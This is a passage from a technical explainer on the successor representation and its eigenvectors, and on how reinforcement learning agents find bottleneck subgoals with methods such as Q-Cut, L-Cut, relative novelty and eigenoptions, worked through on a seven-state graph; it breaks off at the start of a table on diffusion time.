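For M(1, 3), the first terms are 0 for the start, 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 for the direct step, and 0.81 × 1/4 = 0.20 for the route through state 2. The later terms bring the total to 2.51. Multiplying the whole sum by γT moves every term one place along, which leaves the same sum without its first term I. So γTM = M − I, and therefore

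M = (I − γT)⁻¹

Reinforcement learning researchers find M useful because it separates the moves from the rewards. The value of a state is its row of M multiplied by the list of rewards. If each visit to state 6 brings a reward of 1, the value of state 1 is 0.49. If the reward moves to state 2, the value of state 1 becomes 1.94, and the agent doesn't have to relearn how states follow each other. These values assume the agent keeps moving at random. A better policy for the new reward would have a different M.

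### Learning M from single moves

The agent doesn't need to know T. The visits to j from s consist of the present one, if s is j, plus γ times the visits to j from wherever the agent goes next. For example, M(d, 3) is 0.9 times the average of M(3, 3) and M(4, 3), which is 0.9 × (3.07 + 1.11)/2 = 1.88. An agent can use this relation to correct a running estimate M̂ after each move from s to s′:

M̂(s, j) ← M̂(s, j) + η [ 1{s = j} + γ M̂(s′, j) − M̂(s, j) ]

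Here 1{s = j} equals 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise, and η is a learning rate such as 0.1. The rule applies to every j, so one move updates a whole row. It is a form of temporal-difference learning, the standard way for an agent to learn the value of states by comparing successive predictions, except that it predicts visits instead of rewards.

Suppose that M̂ starts as the identity matrix, so that the only state predicted from each state is itself, and that γ is 0.9 and η is 0.1. In the first run, the agent moves from 3 to d and then to 4. The first move raises M̂(3, d) from 0 to 0.09, and the second raises M̂(d, 4) from 0 to 0.09. When the agent moves from 3 to d again in the second run, M̂(3, d) rises to 0.171, and M̂(3, 4) rises from 0 to 0.0081 because M̂(d, 4) is already 0.09. Over many moves, predictions spread back in this way from each state to the states that lead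 to it.

The agent never builds a graph, but this does not save memory on a small task. For an open grid of 100 by 100 squares, M has 100 million entries, one for every pair of states, while the graph has fewer than 20,000 edges. The rule has other advantages. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) point out in *Eigenoption Discovery through the Deep Successor Representation* that the memory does not grow with the number of moves observed, that the rule works with actions whose outcomes are random, and that it doesn't assume that every move has a reverse. The rule also extends to neural networks, which are needed for tasks with too many states to list.

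### Why the eigenvectors are the same

Take an eigenvector v of I − T with eigenvalue λ. One random step multiplies it by 1 − λ, so t steps multiply it by (1 − λ)ᵗ. Applying M to v therefore gives

Mv = v + γ(1 − λ)v + γ²(1 − λ)²v + … = v / (1 − γ(1 − λ))

Multiplying v by M only rescales it, so v is also an eigenvector of M, with eigenvalue 1/(1 − γ(1 − λ)). We can check this with the row for state 1 in the table above. Multiplying its entries by the second eigenvector's values, 1, 1, 0.76, 0, −0.76, −1 and −1, and adding the products gives 4.79. This matches the formula, since the eigenvector's value at state 1 is 1 and 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.879) = 4.79.

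A small λ gives a large eigenvalue of M, so the order reverses. These are the eigenvalues for the seven-state graph at three discount factors:

| I − T | M, γ = 0.5 | M, γ = 0.9 | M, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.121 | 1.78 | 4.79 | 7.71 |
| 0.771 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 1.29 |
| 1.379 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 (twice) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1.729 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

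The constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue of M, 1/(1 − γ), and the pattern that separates the rooms has the second largest. *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman, 2014), which first set out this equivalence, describes the useful vector as the eigenvector of the successor representation with the "second smallest eigenvalue". That description is correct for the Laplacian but not for M. In the seven-state graph with γ = 0.9, the second smallest eigenvalue of M is 0.69, and one of its eigenvectors separates only states 1 and 2, two corners of the same triangle.

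Machado and colleagues restated the result as a theorem with a line-by-line proof, and made the reversed order of the eigenvalues explicit. They argue that the reversal helps in practice because errors in the estimated matrix affect the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors less than the smallest ones. Their formula can also be solved for λ₂, so the learned matrix M also gives the lower bound on the NCut of any split. For example, if an agent finds that the second eigenvalue of its M is 4.79, then λ₂ = 1 − (1 − 1/4.79)/0.9 = 0.121.

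### The square root of the degree

In the theorem, the eigenvectors of M match those of the symmetric normalised Laplacian, I − D^(-1/2) W D^(-1/2), only after multiplication by D^(1/2). The published formula has a factor of 1/γ as well, but that rescales the whole vector and has no effect. The square root is the one that a program has to divide out of the symmetric Laplacian's eigenvectors. To see where it comes from, apply that Laplacian to D^(1/2)v:

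D^(1/2)v − D^(-1/2)Wv = D^(1/2)(v − D⁻¹Wv) = D^(1/2)(I − T)v = λ D^(1/2)v

The vector v itself is the one the sweep cut needs, and M gives it directly.

However, M is not symmetric. M(1, 3) is 2.51 and M(3, 1) is 1.68, because state 3 has three edges and state 1 has two. A program must therefore compute the right eigenvectors, which solve Mv = κv for an eigenvalue κ. If it transposes M by mistake, each entry of the eigenvector is multiplied by its state's number of edges. State 3 then has the value 3 × 0.76 ≈ 2.27 and state 1 has the value 2, so the highest value is at the state beside the doorway instead of the far corner.

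Degrees are positive, so neither factor changes a sign. Splitting the states at zero therefore gives the same result with any of these vectors, but the order of the states in a sweep cut may change. If all states have the same degree, the factors change neither the split nor the order. Machado and colleagues note that equal degrees are common in reinforcement learning, where the same actions are often available in every state. In a gridworld with four actions, for instance, a move into a wall usually leaves the agent in place, which adds an edge from the square to itself and brings its degree up to four.

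### When the equivalence holds

The derivation used only powers of T, so M and T share their eigenvectors under any policy. The link with cuts also requires T to describe a random walk on the task graph, T = D⁻¹W, with W symmetric, so that in the long run the agent makes each move as often as its reverse. Without this, the second eigenvector no longer solves the relaxed NCut problem and may not even exist as a real vector. For example, if an agent always moves clockwise around a ring of four states, the eigenvalues of T are 1, −1, i and −i, so there is no well-defined second-largest eigenvalue. M can be used with one-way moves, as Machado and colleagues say, in the sense that the agent can still learn it, but Cheeger's inequality and the crossing probabilities, as set out for symmetric weights, no longer apply.

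The discount factor γ changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors, so each row of the table above belongs to one eigenvector. The exception is γ = 0, where M is the identity matrix and every pattern is an eigenvector. A larger γ makes the second eigenvector stand out more. Its eigenvalue is 1.6 times the third at γ = 0.5, 3.8 times at 0.9 and 6.0 times at 0.99, and the ratio approaches λ₃/λ₂, or 6.4, as γ approaches 1. An agent with a rough estimate of M should therefore recover this eigenvector more easily if γ is large.

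Temporal-difference learning can take a long time to converge when γ is large. *The hippocampus as a predictive map* (2017) describes a faster method, in which an agent learns M with a modest discount factor, computes its eigenvectors and reconstructs M using the eigenvalues that a larger discount factor would give. In the paper's simulations, this approximated the long-horizon matrix with much less training. Keeping only the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues also filtered noise out of a partly learned M without blurring its predictions across walls.

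A change of policy changes the eigenvalues and the eigenvectors. Suppose the walker in the seven-state graph prefers or avoids the doorway, which we can represent by again varying the weight of the two edges at d:

| Weight of the doorway edges | Probability of stepping from 3 to d | λ₂ | Second eigenvalue of M (γ = 0.9) | Value at state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 8.74 | 0.97 |
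| 1 | 0.33 | 0.121 | 4.79 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.368 | 2.32 | 0.26 |

The doorway looks less like a bottleneck when the agent keeps heading for it. In the last row, λ₃ is 0.558, only 1.5 times λ₂, so the gap between them that indicates two separate regions has mostly disappeared.

The problem is worse for a fully trained agent that follows a shortest route to state 6 from everywhere and stays there. T then has the eigenvalue 1 once and otherwise only 0, so M has the eigenvalue 10 once and otherwise only 1. The eigenvectors of M with eigenvalue 1 are zero everywhere except on states 1, 2 and 5, the three states that no move leads into. They no longer show the doorway, although every route from the left room passes through it. To find bottlenecks this way, an agent should learn M while it still moves at random, or keep a separate M for a random policy. Stachenfeld and colleagues assumed a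 random walk when they computed eigenvectors. They add that the learned vectors depend on how the agent samples the task, so parts it visits more often take up more of the representation.

### From M to subgoals

Stachenfeld and colleagues offered M as an account of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, and suggested that the neighbouring entorhinal cortex encodes M's eigenvectors. In 2014 they proposed using the eigenvectors for planning, by thresholding the second one to split the states and then splitting each part the same way, as Shi and Malik do with images. They tried this on a simulated enclosure with four rooms. The second eigenvector was nearly uniform in each half, with opposite signs on the left and right, and changed steeply but smoothly at the doorway. Splitting again divided each half into its two rooms.

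The 2017 paper uses several eigenvectors of one matrix instead. To find k regions, it takes about log k of the eigenvectors that vary most slowly and replaces each positive value with 1 and each negative value with 0. Two such vectors can label four rooms, because each state gets one of the four pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The procedure then cuts every edge that joins states with different labels, and the states at the ends of the cut edges are the subgoals. The eigenvector that varies most slowly gives the subgoals between the two largest and most separate groups, and each further eigenvector adds more local subgoals, so the agent gets a list in order of priority.

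This avoids computing new eigenvectors for each part, but it relies on the higher eigenvectors, which Shi and Malik found unreliable when used one at a time. In a row of four equal rooms, the third eigenvector changes sign at the two outer doorways. If the rooms differ in size, it may change sign inside a room instead, and the procedure would place a subgoal there.

Stachenfeld and colleagues ran the procedure on an environment with several compartments, where the subgoals tended to fall near the doorways, and on a task with two successive choices, where they tended to fall near the decision points. The second result is easy to explain with a symmetric tree, where the second eigenvector is positive on one branch, negative on the other and zero at the fork, so the cut falls beside the first choice. Although the task has no rooms, the eigenvector still separates the states that follow one choice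 from those that follow the other.

These simulations are illustrations rather than tests. Most of them used an M computed from a known T instead of a learned one, and in 2014 the split of the four rooms was judged by eye. They show where the subgoals fall, but not whether an agent that uses them learns faster. An agent with a learned M would also need information that M alone does not supply. To find the states beside the cut, it must know which states are neighbours, although it can notice this as it moves from a positive state to a negative one. It also needs a rule for when to stop, such as the limit that Şimşek and colleagues set on the NCut.

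### Running the relation backwards

M can also be computed from the eigenvectors, which can spare an agent much of the learning. In a large task, an agent may describe each state by a limited set of numbers, called features, instead of keeping a separate entry for every state. The successor features of a state are the expected discounted sums of these numbers over the future, and an agent normally has to learn them, usually with a neural network. *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, November 2026) removes this step by using eigenvectors of T as the features. Each successor feature is then the feature multiplied by 1/(1 − γμ), where μ is the feature's eigenvalue. In the seven-state graph with γ = 0.9, this factor is 4.79 for the second eigenvector, which is also its eigenvalue in M.

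The agent then only needs to learn how the reward depends on the features, which is a linear regression. Suppose the reward is 1 for each visit to state 6. Using only the constant pattern and the second eigenvector, the estimated values are 0.41 for state 1 and 2.09 for state 6. The true values for a random walker are 0.49 and 2.63. An agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest estimate would go from state 1 through the doorway into the triangle that contains state 6. There it could not tell state 6 from state 5, because the two states have the same entry in each of these patterns and differ only in the other eigenvectors.

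Côté-Gauthier and colleagues keep the features fixed by computing them for a reference policy, the random walk, while the agent acts greedily on the random walk's values. With a single positive reward and deterministic moves, this greedy policy reaches the goal, because each step that does not reach it leads to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times as high, and values can't grow forever. Their features describe state-action pairs instead of states alone, because an average over all actions does not determine the effect of any single one.

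They tested the method in a 12 by 12 maze with 84 open squares and four actions, giving 336 state-action pairs, and kept 128 eigenvectors. The goal switched between two places every 250,000 steps. Agents with spectral features stayed close to the maximum return through every switch. DQN, a neural-network agent that learns the values of actions directly, and SimpleSF, one that learns successor features, lost most of their return each time. The comparison favours the spectral agents, as the authors acknowledge. One spectral agent received a complete map of the transitions in advance and the other could read its current square directly, while the two networks had to work from images.

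In one of their tests, an agent that built the graph from its own moves did better when the edge weights recorded only whether it had seen a transition, rather than how often. Counts reflect the routes the agent had come to prefer, while the yes-or-no record approaches the graph of a random walk.

The method can still fail at a bottleneck. In one example, a narrow corridor with lava walls separates a mouse from a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, and touching the lava gives a reward of −1. A random walker in the corridor will probably touch the lava before it gets through, so the values fall towards the corridor. A mouse that acts greedily on these values therefore avoids the only passage to the cheese.

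## How does an agent find bottlenecks in its own experience and turn them into subgoals?

An agent can find the passage first and make it a subgoal, rather than act on a random walker's values as the mouse did. It records its moves, turns them into a graph, cuts the graph and trains an option to reach each state beside the cut that it accepts as a subgoal. Menache and colleagues' Q-Cut algorithm keeps one graph of everything the agent has seen and uses no eigenvectors. L-Cut, from Şimşek and colleagues' 2005 paper, builds many small graphs from recent moves and cuts each one with the second eigenvector.

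### Q-Cut

Q-Cut runs alongside Q-learning, in which the agent estimates the discounted reward for taking each action in each state and corrects the estimate after every move. The agent also stores its transitions. From time to time it picks a source state and a target state and looks for the lowest-weight set of edges whose removal leaves no route from the source to the target.

The choice of source and target depends on the task. Menache and colleagues suggest choosing two states that are far apart in time or distance, or two with a special role, such as the start and the goal. If the agent starts in the left room of a maze and the goal is in the right room, the source can be any state in the left room and the target can be the goal, because the agent is looking for the bottlenecks between them.

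To find the minimum cut, the one with the smallest total capacity, the agent treats the graph as a network of pipes. Each edge carries flow in one direction, up to a limit called its capacity. The capacity of the edge from i to j is the share of visits to i that led to j. The largest possible flow from source to target equals the total capacity of the minimum cut between them, so an algorithm that finds one also finds the other.

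Suppose a random walker has explored the seven-state graph for a long time, and the agent picks state 1 as the source and state 6 as the target. The edge from 3 to d has capacity 1/3, because the walker at state 3 goes to the doorway a third of the time. The edge from d to 4 has capacity 1/2. All flow from 1 to 6 must cross both edges, so it can't exceed 1/3, and the minimum cut removes the edge from 3 to d. Q-Cut then takes the state at the far end of each cut edge as a bottleneck, here only the doorway. If the source is in the right triangle and the target in the left, the cut removes the edge from 4 to d, and the far end is the doorway again. If every edge had capacity 1, the cuts on either side of the doorway would tie, and the agent might pick state 4 instead.

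The cheapest cut may still be a poor one, so the agent scores it before using it:

quality = |Nₛ| |Nₜ| / A

Here |Nₛ| and |Nₜ| are the numbers of states on the source's side and the target's side, and A is the number of edges between them. The cut at the doorway scores 3 × 4 / 1 = 12, while a cut that isolates state 1 scores only 1 × 6 / 2 = 3. If every edge has weight 1, the score is the number of states in the graph divided by the RatioCut, so a high score means a low RatioCut. The agent accepts a cut if its score exceeds a threshold. The right threshold depends on the size of the task, since a cut between two rooms of 50 squares each, joined by a single edge, scores 2,500. Menache and colleagues suggest setting the threshold in advance from an analysis of the problem, or lowering it during learning if no cut passes.

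Q-Cut finds a minimum cut and then scores it by a different measure, so the minimum cut's bias towards corners can make it miss a doorway. Suppose two rooms of 50 squares each meet at a doorway three squares wide, the goal is in a corner, and the agent moves at random. The minimum cut isolates the goal by removing two edges. Its quality is 1 × 99 / 2, or about 50, while the doorway's would be 50 × 50 / 3, or about 833. The agent rejects the cut around the goal and never scores the doorway unless it tries a different target. Şimşek and colleagues point out that Q-Cut could instead use the spectral method, which needs no source or target and searches directly for a cut with a low RatioCut.

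### From a cut to an option

Once the agent has accepted a bottleneck, it needs a policy for getting there. It learns one through experience replay, without further practice. It goes through its stored transitions again, with an artificial reward at the bottleneck, and updates its value estimates as if each move had just happened. The option can start in any state on the source's side of the cut.

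The agent then learns when to use the option in the same way as it learns about single moves. If it starts option o in state s and the option ends k steps later in state s′, the agent updates its estimate with

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏ max Q(s′, a) − Q(s, o) ]

where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards along the way, α is a learning rate and the maximum is over all the actions and options available in s′. In the seven-state graph with γ = 0.9, an option that goes from state 1 to the doorway in two steps raises or lowers the estimate at state 1 towards 0.81 times the best estimate at the doorway, plus any reward on the way.

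Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut in two mazes with two rooms each, one with a single wide passage and one with two separate passages. The agent started each episode (one trip from start to goal) somewhere in the left room. It moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.9 and received a reward only at the goal. Every 1,000 steps, it looked for a cut between the goal and a random state in the left room. On average over 50 runs, Q-Cut reached the goal in noticeably fewer steps than plain Q-learning within two or three episodes, and it came close to the best possible performance after 20 to 30. McGovern and Barto's diverse density method had needed about 25 episodes for a significant improvement in the maze with the single passage. A map of how often the agents visited each square after 25 episodes shows the Q-learning agent still wandering around the left room and the Q-Cut agent mostly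 on the way to the passages.

This test gave Q-Cut a well-chosen target. The graph contains only states the agent has visited, so the agent can use the goal as a target only after reaching it once. The gain therefore comes mainly from faster learning after the first success, as with diverse density, although Q-Cut needs far fewer successes.

### Larger mazes and whole-graph clustering

A single cut of the whole graph works less well as the graph grows, because the best cut between two distant states may miss the doorways elsewhere. Segmented Q-Cut instead splits the graph at every good cut and then cuts each segment separately. The sources for a segment are the bottlenecks that lead into it, and the targets are states some distance away. Before each cut, the agent adds to the segment any newly visited states it can reach without crossing an earlier cut.

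In a maze with six rooms, this version clearly outperformed Q-learning. On average, it found its first bottleneck halfway through the first episode, the second at the start of the second episode and the third halfway through that episode. The agent therefore had a subgoal before it first reached the goal. Diverse density cannot find one that early because it needs successful runs.

Mannor, Menache and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering*, divided the whole graph into several regions at once instead of looking for individual bottleneck states. They applied a clustering algorithm to the agent's map of transitions and trained options for moving to the different regions. They also tried a map that marks places where the estimated value changes steeply, since more exploration might help there. They reported significant speedups, especially early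 in learning. Like Q-Cut, this method needs a graph of everything the agent has visited.

### Why L-Cut looks only at recent moves

Cutting the whole graph has a drawback that more computing power would not remove. Şimşek and colleagues illustrate it with an open grid that has one extra edge, a shortcut between two distant squares. The ends of the shortcut are access states, because each offers the only one-step move from its neighbourhood to the other part of the grid. The cut with the lowest NCut runs across the middle of the grid and crosses the shortcut, but it also crosses many ordinary edges, so 20 other states border it along with the two access states. Every other cut either misses the shortcut or also borders many irrelevant states.

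Suppose instead that the agent uses only a short walk, in which it wanders around one end of the shortcut, takes it and wanders around the other end. The graph of those moves is two patches of squares joined by one edge. The second eigenvector separates the patches, and the best cut crosses only the shortcut. *Local Graph Partitioning as a Basis for Generating Temporally-Extended Actions* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of leaving one's house. The front door matters to anyone inside, but a cut through all the places that person ever visits would probably fall somewhere else.

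L-Cut repeatedly builds a new graph from the last 500 steps, or from the whole episode if it is shorter. It makes a sweep cut of each graph, and if the NCut is below 0.05, the states at both ends of the cut edges count as hits. Şimşek and colleagues also considered keeping the full graph and cutting only the neighbourhood of a randomly chosen state. They expected this to find the access states too, but the agent would have to store the whole graph.

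### Voting over many samples

A single local graph is unreliable. In an open room without doorways, a random walk may spend a while in one corner, drift across the room and then stay in another. The graph of that walk has a narrow middle, although the room does not. L-Cut therefore counts how many graphs included each state and in how many of these the state was a hit. An access state should be a hit more often than other states.

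In *Behavioral Building Blocks for Autonomous Agents*, Şimşek (2008) measured this difference in a grid with two shortcuts. The agent took 10,000 random walks of 500 steps, and each walk's graph contained 153 states on average. With a stricter NCut limit of 0.02, the four shortcut ends were hits in more than 8% of the graphs that contained them, compared with less than 4% for every other state.

Statistical decision theory shows how to turn these rates into a rule. Suppose that every access state is a hit with probability p and every other state with probability q, and that the graphs are independent samples. After a state has appeared in n graphs and been a hit in h of them, the rule that minimizes the expected cost of mistakes accepts the state if

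h/n > ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] / L + ln(C) / (nL), with L = ln[p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))]

C is how many times worse a false subgoal is than a missed one, multiplied by the number of ordinary states per access state. Şimşek set both factors to 100, so C is 10,000. In the grid with two shortcuts, Şimşek estimated p as 0.105 and q as 0.014. The threshold is then about 0.046 + 4.4/n, so a state that has appeared in 10 graphs needs 5 hits, and one that has appeared in 200 needs 14. After 200 graphs, a typical shortcut end would have about 21 hits and an ordinary state about 3. In each of 100 trials, this rule found at least one end of each shortcut and accepted no other state. In a second grid, with several rooms and seven doorways, it found every doorway or a square next to it in all 100 trials.

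These tests favour the method because Şimşek estimated p and q in the same grids, knowing the right answers, which an agent in a new task can't do. The 2005 paper uses a simpler rule, with numbers chosen by intuition: it accepts a state after more than 10 appearances if the state was a hit in more than a quarter of them. A quarter is more than twice the average hit rate of the shortcut ends, so an agent on a random walk would probably miss most of them with this rule. A looser NCut limit would raise the rates, but the agent can't know beforehand by how much.

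The option for an accepted state can start from states on the opposite side of the cuts that produced the hits, if they were within 10 steps of the subgoal in the local graph. The agent learns the option's policy by replay, as in Q-Cut. The option stops when the agent reaches the subgoal or leaves the set of starting states.

### Results in two rooms and a taxi

In the gridworld with two rooms, L-Cut found the doorway or a square next to it in every trial, and the agent learned to reach the goal in far fewer steps than with Q-learning alone. A control agent chose its subgoals at random, at a rate that gave it as many options as L-Cut on average, and trained its options in a similar way. It gained nothing from them, so the location of the subgoals matters, not just the number of options.

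L-Cut also needed a penalty of one millionth for every move. Without it, all actions looked equally good early in learning, and the agent had no reason to prefer a single move to an option that took ten steps.

The second test was the taxi task, which Dietterich introduced in 2000. A taxi on a 5-by-5 grid must drive to a passenger at one of four marked squares, pick the passenger up and deliver them to another marked square. The task has 500 states: 25 taxi positions, 5 places for the passenger (one of them inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. In 2004, Şimşek and Barto counted 72 access states in the task. The taxi reaches 32 of these by completing a subtask, either arriving at the passenger's square or picking the passenger up. In the other 40, the taxi is on one of two squares in the middle of the grid, where walls narrow the way.

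Over 100 trials, L-Cut found 12.23 subgoals on average. Of these, 93.2% involved reaching or picking up the passenger, and 4.3% were the two squares in the middle. It therefore found about 11 of the 32 subtask states per trial, but only about one of the 40 navigational states every two trials.

The structure of the task graph can explain this imbalance. Picking up the passenger moves the taxi from a copy of the grid where the passenger is waiting to one where the passenger is on board. This move happens only once per episode, so if the taxi makes a few dozen moves before and after it, the NCut of the split is very low. The middle squares are a weaker bottleneck because the taxi crosses them repeatedly as it moves back and forth on the small grid. The subgoals are also likely to appear early in learning, because once the taxi has learned to reach the passenger in a few moves, the episode's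 graph is too small for any cut to meet the NCut limit of 0.05.

The number and type of subgoals depend heavily on how large a share of hits the vote requires. Three versions of L-Cut, all with an NCut limit of 0.05, gave these results in the taxi task:

| Version | Share of hits required | Subgoals per run | Passenger subgoals | Navigational subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper, 2004 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 100% | 0% |
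| Earlier report | 0.1 | 30.0 | 52% | 12% |
| 2005 paper | 0.25 | 12.23 | 93.2% | 4.3% |

In the earlier report, another 35% of the subgoals Şimşek and colleagues found were within two moves of an access state. The versions also differed in some details of the cut and the learning method, so the vote may not explain the whole difference. With the strictest vote, the agent learned faster than Q-learning at first but then lost its lead, and Şimşek and colleagues could not explain why.

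Sensitivity tests for the 2005 version covered NCut limits of 0.05 and 0.01 and six voting thresholds between 0.05 and 0.5. Performance declined gradually as the vote became stricter, but no setting did worse than Q-learning, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on careful tuning of these parameters. The results fit poorly with the assumption that a false subgoal is a hundred times as harmful as a missed one, because accepting more states was better, at least in the taxi task. Most of the extra subgoals were probably close to useful ones, as in the earlier report, so they may have done the agent little harm.

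### Relative novelty

An agent can also look for access states without building a graph. In the relative novelty algorithm of Şimşek and Barto, the agent counts its visits to each state and resets the counts at the start of each episode or after a set number of moves. The novelty of a group of states is 1/√n, where n is their average number of visits. Each time the agent passes through a state, it scores that state by dividing the novelty of the seven states starting with that one by the novelty of the seven states before it. If the agent has visited the earlier states nine times each and the later ones only once, the score is 1 divided by 1/3, or 3. A high score suggests that the agent has just left a familiar region for a new one.

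In random walks through two rooms, the doorway's relative novelty score was above 2 on 7.1% of visits, compared with 0.56% for other squares. The agent then applied the same decision rule as L-Cut, counting each score above 2 as a hit, and found the doorway in 25 of 30 runs. It was less precise in the six-room maze from the Q-Cut tests, where it found an average of 15.3 subgoals per run. Of these, 30% were doorways, 24% were next to one, and the rest were further away. The agent still learned much faster than with Q-learning. In the two-room and taxi tasks, L-Cut did slightly better than relative novelty in later episodes.

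Relative novelty and L-Cut share some limitations because both depend on short stretches of experience. In noughts and crosses, an example Şimşek gives, positions never repeat within a game, so the graph of one game is a short line with no regions to separate. Both methods also ignore rewards. In a grid without inner walls, some squares carried a penalty 100 times as large as others, and the low-penalty squares formed two passages that worked like doorways. In 100 random walks of 400,000 steps, each algorithm found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per walk. An agent that had already learned to avoid the high-penalty squares might reveal the passages in its moves, but by then it would need them less for that task.

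### What the methods cost

The time Q-Cut takes to make one cut grows with the cube of the number of states visited. For L-Cut, it grows with the cube of the number of steps in the sample, which stays at 500 however large the task is. For a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the cubes are a trillion for Q-Cut and 125 million for L-Cut. Relative novelty needs only a small, fixed amount of work per move. Menache and colleagues accept Q-Cut's longer computation because they assume that saving experience matters more than saving computation, and because the agent only needs a cut occasionally.

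The published tests do not show this advantage of L-Cut because the taxi task has as many states as the sample has steps. In a larger task, the vote would become the limiting step. The agent must keep two counts for every state it has visited, and a state can become a subgoal only after it has appeared in more than 10 graphs. If each graph of 500 steps covers about 150 states, the agent needs more than 360,000 steps for all 10,000 squares of the larger grid to appear that often. In a task where the agent rarely sees the same state twice, no state would become a subgoal.

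The taxi task shows a related problem. Driving to a passenger at a given square could be one skill, but the agent has four subgoals for it, one for each destination, although the destination doesn't affect the route. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, argue that options for reaching complete states apply only in narrow regions and eventually become too numerous for the agent to handle. Their algorithm picks out the few features that matter for each subgoal, so one option can serve in many situations. Agents using it explored quickly in three image-based tasks with rare rewards, including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

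### How much of the gain comes from the bottlenecks?

Q-Cut and L-Cut both use experience replay to train their options, while the Q-learning agents in the comparisons learn from each move only once. Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether replay alone could explain the gains. In the four-room grid, which has 104 states, they gave one agent the four doorways as subgoals after 20 episodes, and it trained its options by replay. A second agent created no options. Also after 20 episodes, it replayed its whole experience four times to update its estimates for the main task, which took the same number of updates. Averaged over 50 runs, both agents improved sharply and by the same amount.

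The random-subgoal control in the L-Cut tests does not answer this objection. It shows that options that lead to the wrong places don't help, but the random agent used its replay to learn routes to those places, not to improve its estimates for the main task. An agent with replay and no options would have been a stronger control. Without one, the tests show that L-Cut finds sensible subgoals and that agents with these subgoals beat plain Q-learning, but not that the agents needed the subgoals to do so.

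Jong and colleagues also found that good options can slow learning. An agent that could use perfect options for all four doorways from the first episode and from every state did worse than Q-learning. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway. Until the agent first found the goal, it chose at random among single moves and options, and any option it chose would take it back to a doorway. The options helped when the agent received them after 20 episodes, or when it could not use them in the room with the goal. L-Cut applies a similar limit, since its options start only within 10 steps of the subgoal. But the agent may cut the graph on either side of a doorway, so the option can sometimes start in the goal's room and lead the agent out.

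The benefit also depends on how the agent explores. A common method is to start with optimistic value estimates, so that the agent tries every action until experience lowers its estimate. With this method, agents with and without options learned at the same speed in the four rooms, even when one of the options led straight to the goal, because each agent still had to try every inferior action often enough to learn that it was inferior.

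Options were more useful when they replaced single moves instead of adding to them. In the study by Jong and colleagues, one agent could choose only doorway options until it reached the goal's room, and only single moves once there. It learned very quickly because it had to evaluate only the doorways and the squares of one room. But it had to know in advance which room contained the goal, and neither Q-Cut nor L-Cut provides that information.

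## Should the agent head for the bottleneck or for the far ends of the eigenvector?

Q-Cut and L-Cut send the agent to the edge of a region. The second eigenvector can also be used to pick targets deep inside the regions, where its values are highest and lowest. In the seven-state graph, these far ends are the corners, 1 and 2 on one side and 5 and 6 on the other, while the doorway d has the value 0. An agent could use the eigenvector to stop at the doorway or to travel from one far end to the other. It could also group the states into clusters and aim for the middle of each.

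The best choice depends on what the options are for. Options that lead to a doorway help an agent that knows its way around, because most routes between regions pass through the doorway. An agent that has not yet found any reward needs to reach places a random walk seldom visits, and doorway options can keep pulling it away from them.

### Eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, treat an eigenvector as a landscape for the agent to climb. The agent ignores the task's reward. For each move from s to s′, it gives itself the reward

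r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

where e(s) is the value of state s in the eigenvector. It also has an extra action, worth 0, that ends the option. The agent learns the policy with the highest discounted sum of these rewards. The option stops in any state where no move has a positive value and can start in all the others. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so each one gives two options, one for climbing and one for descending. These are eigenoptions.

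Suppose the agent starts at state 6 of the seven-state graph and climbs towards the left triangle. The moves along 6–4–d–3–1 earn 0.24, 0.76, 0.76 and 0.24, which add up to 2, or 1.71 with γ = 0.9. The largest rewards come from entering and leaving the doorway d. Because moving from d to 3 still earns 0.76, the eigenoption carries the agent through the doorway to state 1. It stops there because moving to 2 earns nothing and moving back to 3 earns −0.24.

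Machado and colleagues prove that every eigenoption stops in at least one state if the task has finitely many states and γ is below 1. Starting from the highest state, the running total of rewards equals the height of the current state minus the height of the start, so it can never rise above 0. Discounting makes later gains count for less than earlier losses, so no move from the highest state has a positive value, and the option stops there.

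Which state has the highest value can depend on whether the program divides each entry of the symmetric normalised Laplacian's eigenvector by the square root of that state's degree. If the graph leaves out bumps into walls, the square root is 1.41 for a corner square and 2 for a square inside the room. The divided values vary little within a large room, so skipping the division can move the peak from the corner to the interior.

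Eigenoptions also exist where there are no doorways. In an empty 10-by-10 room, they lead to the corners, and in an I-shaped maze, they lead along the corridor. Later eigenvectors vary over shorter distances, so their options tend to be shorter. In the empty room, the fourth eigenoption stops about twice as often as the second. In the four-room grid, the fifth eigenoption is the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway.

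### Diffusion time

Machado and colleagues introduced the diffusion time to compare sets of options without choosing a task. It is the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from one state to another, over all pairs of states. To compute it, they fix a goal, count the walker's steps until it arrives, and repeat this for every possible goal. The diffusion time of the seven-state graph is 14.7 steps. When the agent has options, the walker chooses at random among single moves and the available options, and follows any option it chooses until that option stops.

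In the four rooms, Machado and colleagues gave the walker four doorway options, each of which started in one room and led to the nearest doorway. These options increased the diffusion time. The first few eigenoptions also increased it, but adding enough of them reduced it to far below that of a walker with only single moves.

The seven-state graph shows why a doorway option can slow a random walk. Suppose the walker can choose an option that leads to d from any other state. These are the average numbers of steps it needs:

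| Journey | Single moves only | With the doorway option |
|---|---|---|
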